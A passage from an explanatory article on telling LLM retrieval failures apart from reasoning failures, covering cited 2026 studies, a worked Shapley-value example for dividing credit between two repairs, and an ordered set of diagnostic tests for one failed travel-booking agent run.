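Models also have to retrieve their own earlier conclusions. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extracted a few key conclusions from Qwen3-8B's reasoning on 60 competition maths problems. The model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.387 when given only these conclusions, but 0.127 when they were accompanied by a run of random tokens as long as the original reasoning. An error in the last line of a long proof can therefore be a failure to retrieve something the model worked out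 much earlier. The practical effect seems modest, since accuracy rose by an average of 1.65 points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark when models periodically restated their conclusions while they reasoned.

Reasoning can also make retrieval much better. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through a long text. Without thinking, the models' median accuracy on a 1,000-token passage fell from 100 per cent with 3 records to zero with 20. Thinking raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 groups of models. A thinking model lists the records one by one, and its attention moves to the next record each time.

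This is consistent with the maths experiment, because each step of reasoning in the counting task is itself a search of the text, whereas solving an equation doesn't help find a row in a table. Accuracy still fell when there were many records in a long text, probably because small chances of missing a record add up over many lookups.

Training can create a similar conflict. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on long reasoning examples made some models worse at finding facts in long texts. Restoring the parameters that direct attention recovered much of this ability while keeping the gains in coding. This suggests that retrieval and reasoning depend partly on different parameters, even though training one can damage the other.

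Models that process images as well as text also need their retrieval heads for reasoning. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), switching these heads off lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks much more than switching off random heads did. On one thermodynamics problem, the model replied that there wasn't enough information, although the prompt included the necessary diagram.

### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

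An intervention meant to make retrieval easier can also change how a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested models on the same problems alone and after a long passage of Shakespeare. Each problem contained everything needed to solve it, and the models usually dismissed the passage as irrelevant in a sentence or two.

On olympiad maths, the passage cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5 to 67.8 per cent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66 per cent less and its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 57.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut in reasoning, 74 per cent, when it answered each science question after an unrelated one in the same conversation, but its accuracy fell by less than one point.

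The models mainly cut the reasoning that came after they had found a first answer. To check whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write that part again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21 per cent of the time without irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46 per cent of the time with 16,000 tokens of it.

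Suppose the travel agent mistakenly halves the 520-euro fare, and a researcher then removes 60 steps of old search results from its history and reruns the agent. The agent might check its calculation this time and ask for approval. It had the rule in both runs, so the shorter history fixed a reasoning error. The usual test would count this as a retrieval failure.

### Two repairs and two ways to divide the credit

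An invented experiment shows what such interactions do to the shares. The researcher runs the same tasks under four conditions.

| | Agent's own reasoning | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own retrieval | 20% | 40% |
| Perfect retrieval | 50% | 90% |

Fixing both retrieval and reasoning raises the success rate from 20 to 90 per cent, a gain of 70 percentage points. If the researcher fixes retrieval first, success rises to 50 per cent, so retrieval accounts for 30 points and reasoning for the other 40. If the researcher fixes reasoning first, reasoning accounts for 20 points and retrieval for 50. Retrieval's share of the gain is therefore 43 per cent in one order and 71 per cent in the other, even though the final success rate is the same.

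Averaging the two orders gives

retrieval = (30 + 50) / 2 = 40

reasoning = (40 + 20) / 2 = 30.

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, a contributor that never changes the result must get nothing, and shares must add when two games are combined. These conditions specify how credit should be divided, and the experiment doesn't test any of them.

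Another researcher could reasonably report 30 points for retrieval alone, 20 for reasoning alone, and 20 that appear only when both are perfect. The Shapley value splits those last 20 points equally between retrieval and reasoning by convention, so the equal split is not a finding about the model.

The four success rates also do not determine what happened in individual runs. If the repairs never do harm and each run always responds to them in the same way, both columns below fit the results for 100 runs.

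| Outcome | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without repair | 20 | 20 |
| Only perfect retrieval is enough | 30 | 10 |
| Only perfect reasoning is enough | 20 | 0 |
| Either repair is enough | 0 | 20 |
| Needs both repairs | 20 | 40 |
| Fails even with both | 10 | 10 |

The Shapley values are 40 and 30 in both columns, even though 50 runs respond to just one of the two repairs in the first column and only 10 do in the second.

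One-at-a-time tests overcount blame when either repair alone would rescue a run. Shah gives the example of an agent that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each seems fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to about twice the effect of correcting both. Once one step is correct, changing the other makes no difference. The Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each step.

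Runs that need both repairs cause the opposite problem, because neither repair has any effect alone. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) replaces the components of an investment system one at a time and records a replacement that has no effect as "unresolved", because a later component may not use the improved input. Similarly, if repeating the approval rule changes nothing, the agent may still have failed to retrieve it at first and then misread it when it was repeated.

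### What separate tests can still show

A company can choose a repair without knowing each stage's share of the blame. In the invented experiment, the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time before any repair. If the company can afford only one repair, better retrieval would raise success to 50 per cent and better reasoning to 40. Both repairs would raise it to 90. The average gains, 40 points for retrieval and 30 for reasoning, add up to the gain from both repairs, but each is 10 points more than the gain from making that repair alone.

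Separate tests are therefore useful if researchers report which repair fixed which runs, test both repairs together, and don't claim a single cause for every failure. They should also name the model and describe the rest of the system. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's instructions. It found 183 cases in which a component helped more when more of the others were already present, and the pattern of interference between components reversed between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

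Perfect reasoning with the agent's own retrieval is the hardest condition to create. Telling the agent the right conclusion also gives it the fact, and the oracle in Arya's *RECON* both made facts easier to find and did part of the reasoning. One approximation is to supply a method without the fact, such as "Compare the total price of each booking with any spending limit." This would stop the agent from halving the fare but still leave it to find the 400-euro limit. It also reminds the agent that a limit may exist, which makes retrieval a little easier.

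### An order of tests for one failed run

To diagnose a single failure, a researcher should start with the tests that take the least effort. In the travel run, the researcher would work from the state saved at the end of step 69.

1. **Is the fact in the context?** Search the exact input for step 70 for the approval rule. If the rule is missing or a summary has weakened it, check whether it ever entered the trajectory. The remaining tests still matter, since the agent might have ignored the rule anyway.
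2. **Does a plain rerun fail?** Continue about 20 branches with nothing changed. If most of them ask for approval, the original error was probably a chance slip.
3. **Does a placebo help?** Add a message of similar length and form without the rule. Most of the tasks that Xiao and colleagues rescued with a fresh observation also succeeded when the agent couldn't see its content.
4. **Does the bare fact help?** Add "Any fare above 400 euros needs approval." Compare the result with the placebo branches as well as the unchanged ones.
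5. **Does the stated inference help?** Add "This booking costs 520 euros in total, so it needs approval."

The table assumes that most plain reruns fail.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The placebo helps as much as the bare fact | The interruption helped, and the fact may not have mattered |
| The bare fact helps more than the placebo, and the fact was missing | The agent lost the fact or never gathered it |
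| The bare fact helps more than the placebo, and the fact was present | The agent failed to retrieve the fact or didn't realise that it applied |
| Only the stated inference helps | The agent reasoned badly from the fact, possibly after also failing to retrieve it |
| Nothing helps | The agent fails to carry out the action, or the cause lies elsewhere |

Results will often fall between these rows. Suppose the agent asks for approval in 5 of 20 placebo branches, 12 of 20 with the bare rule, and 19 of 20 with the stated inference. The researcher can report that repeating the rule raised success from 25 to 60 per cent and that stating the inference raised it to 95 per cent. Calling the original error only a retrieval failure or only a reasoning failure would leave out part of that result.
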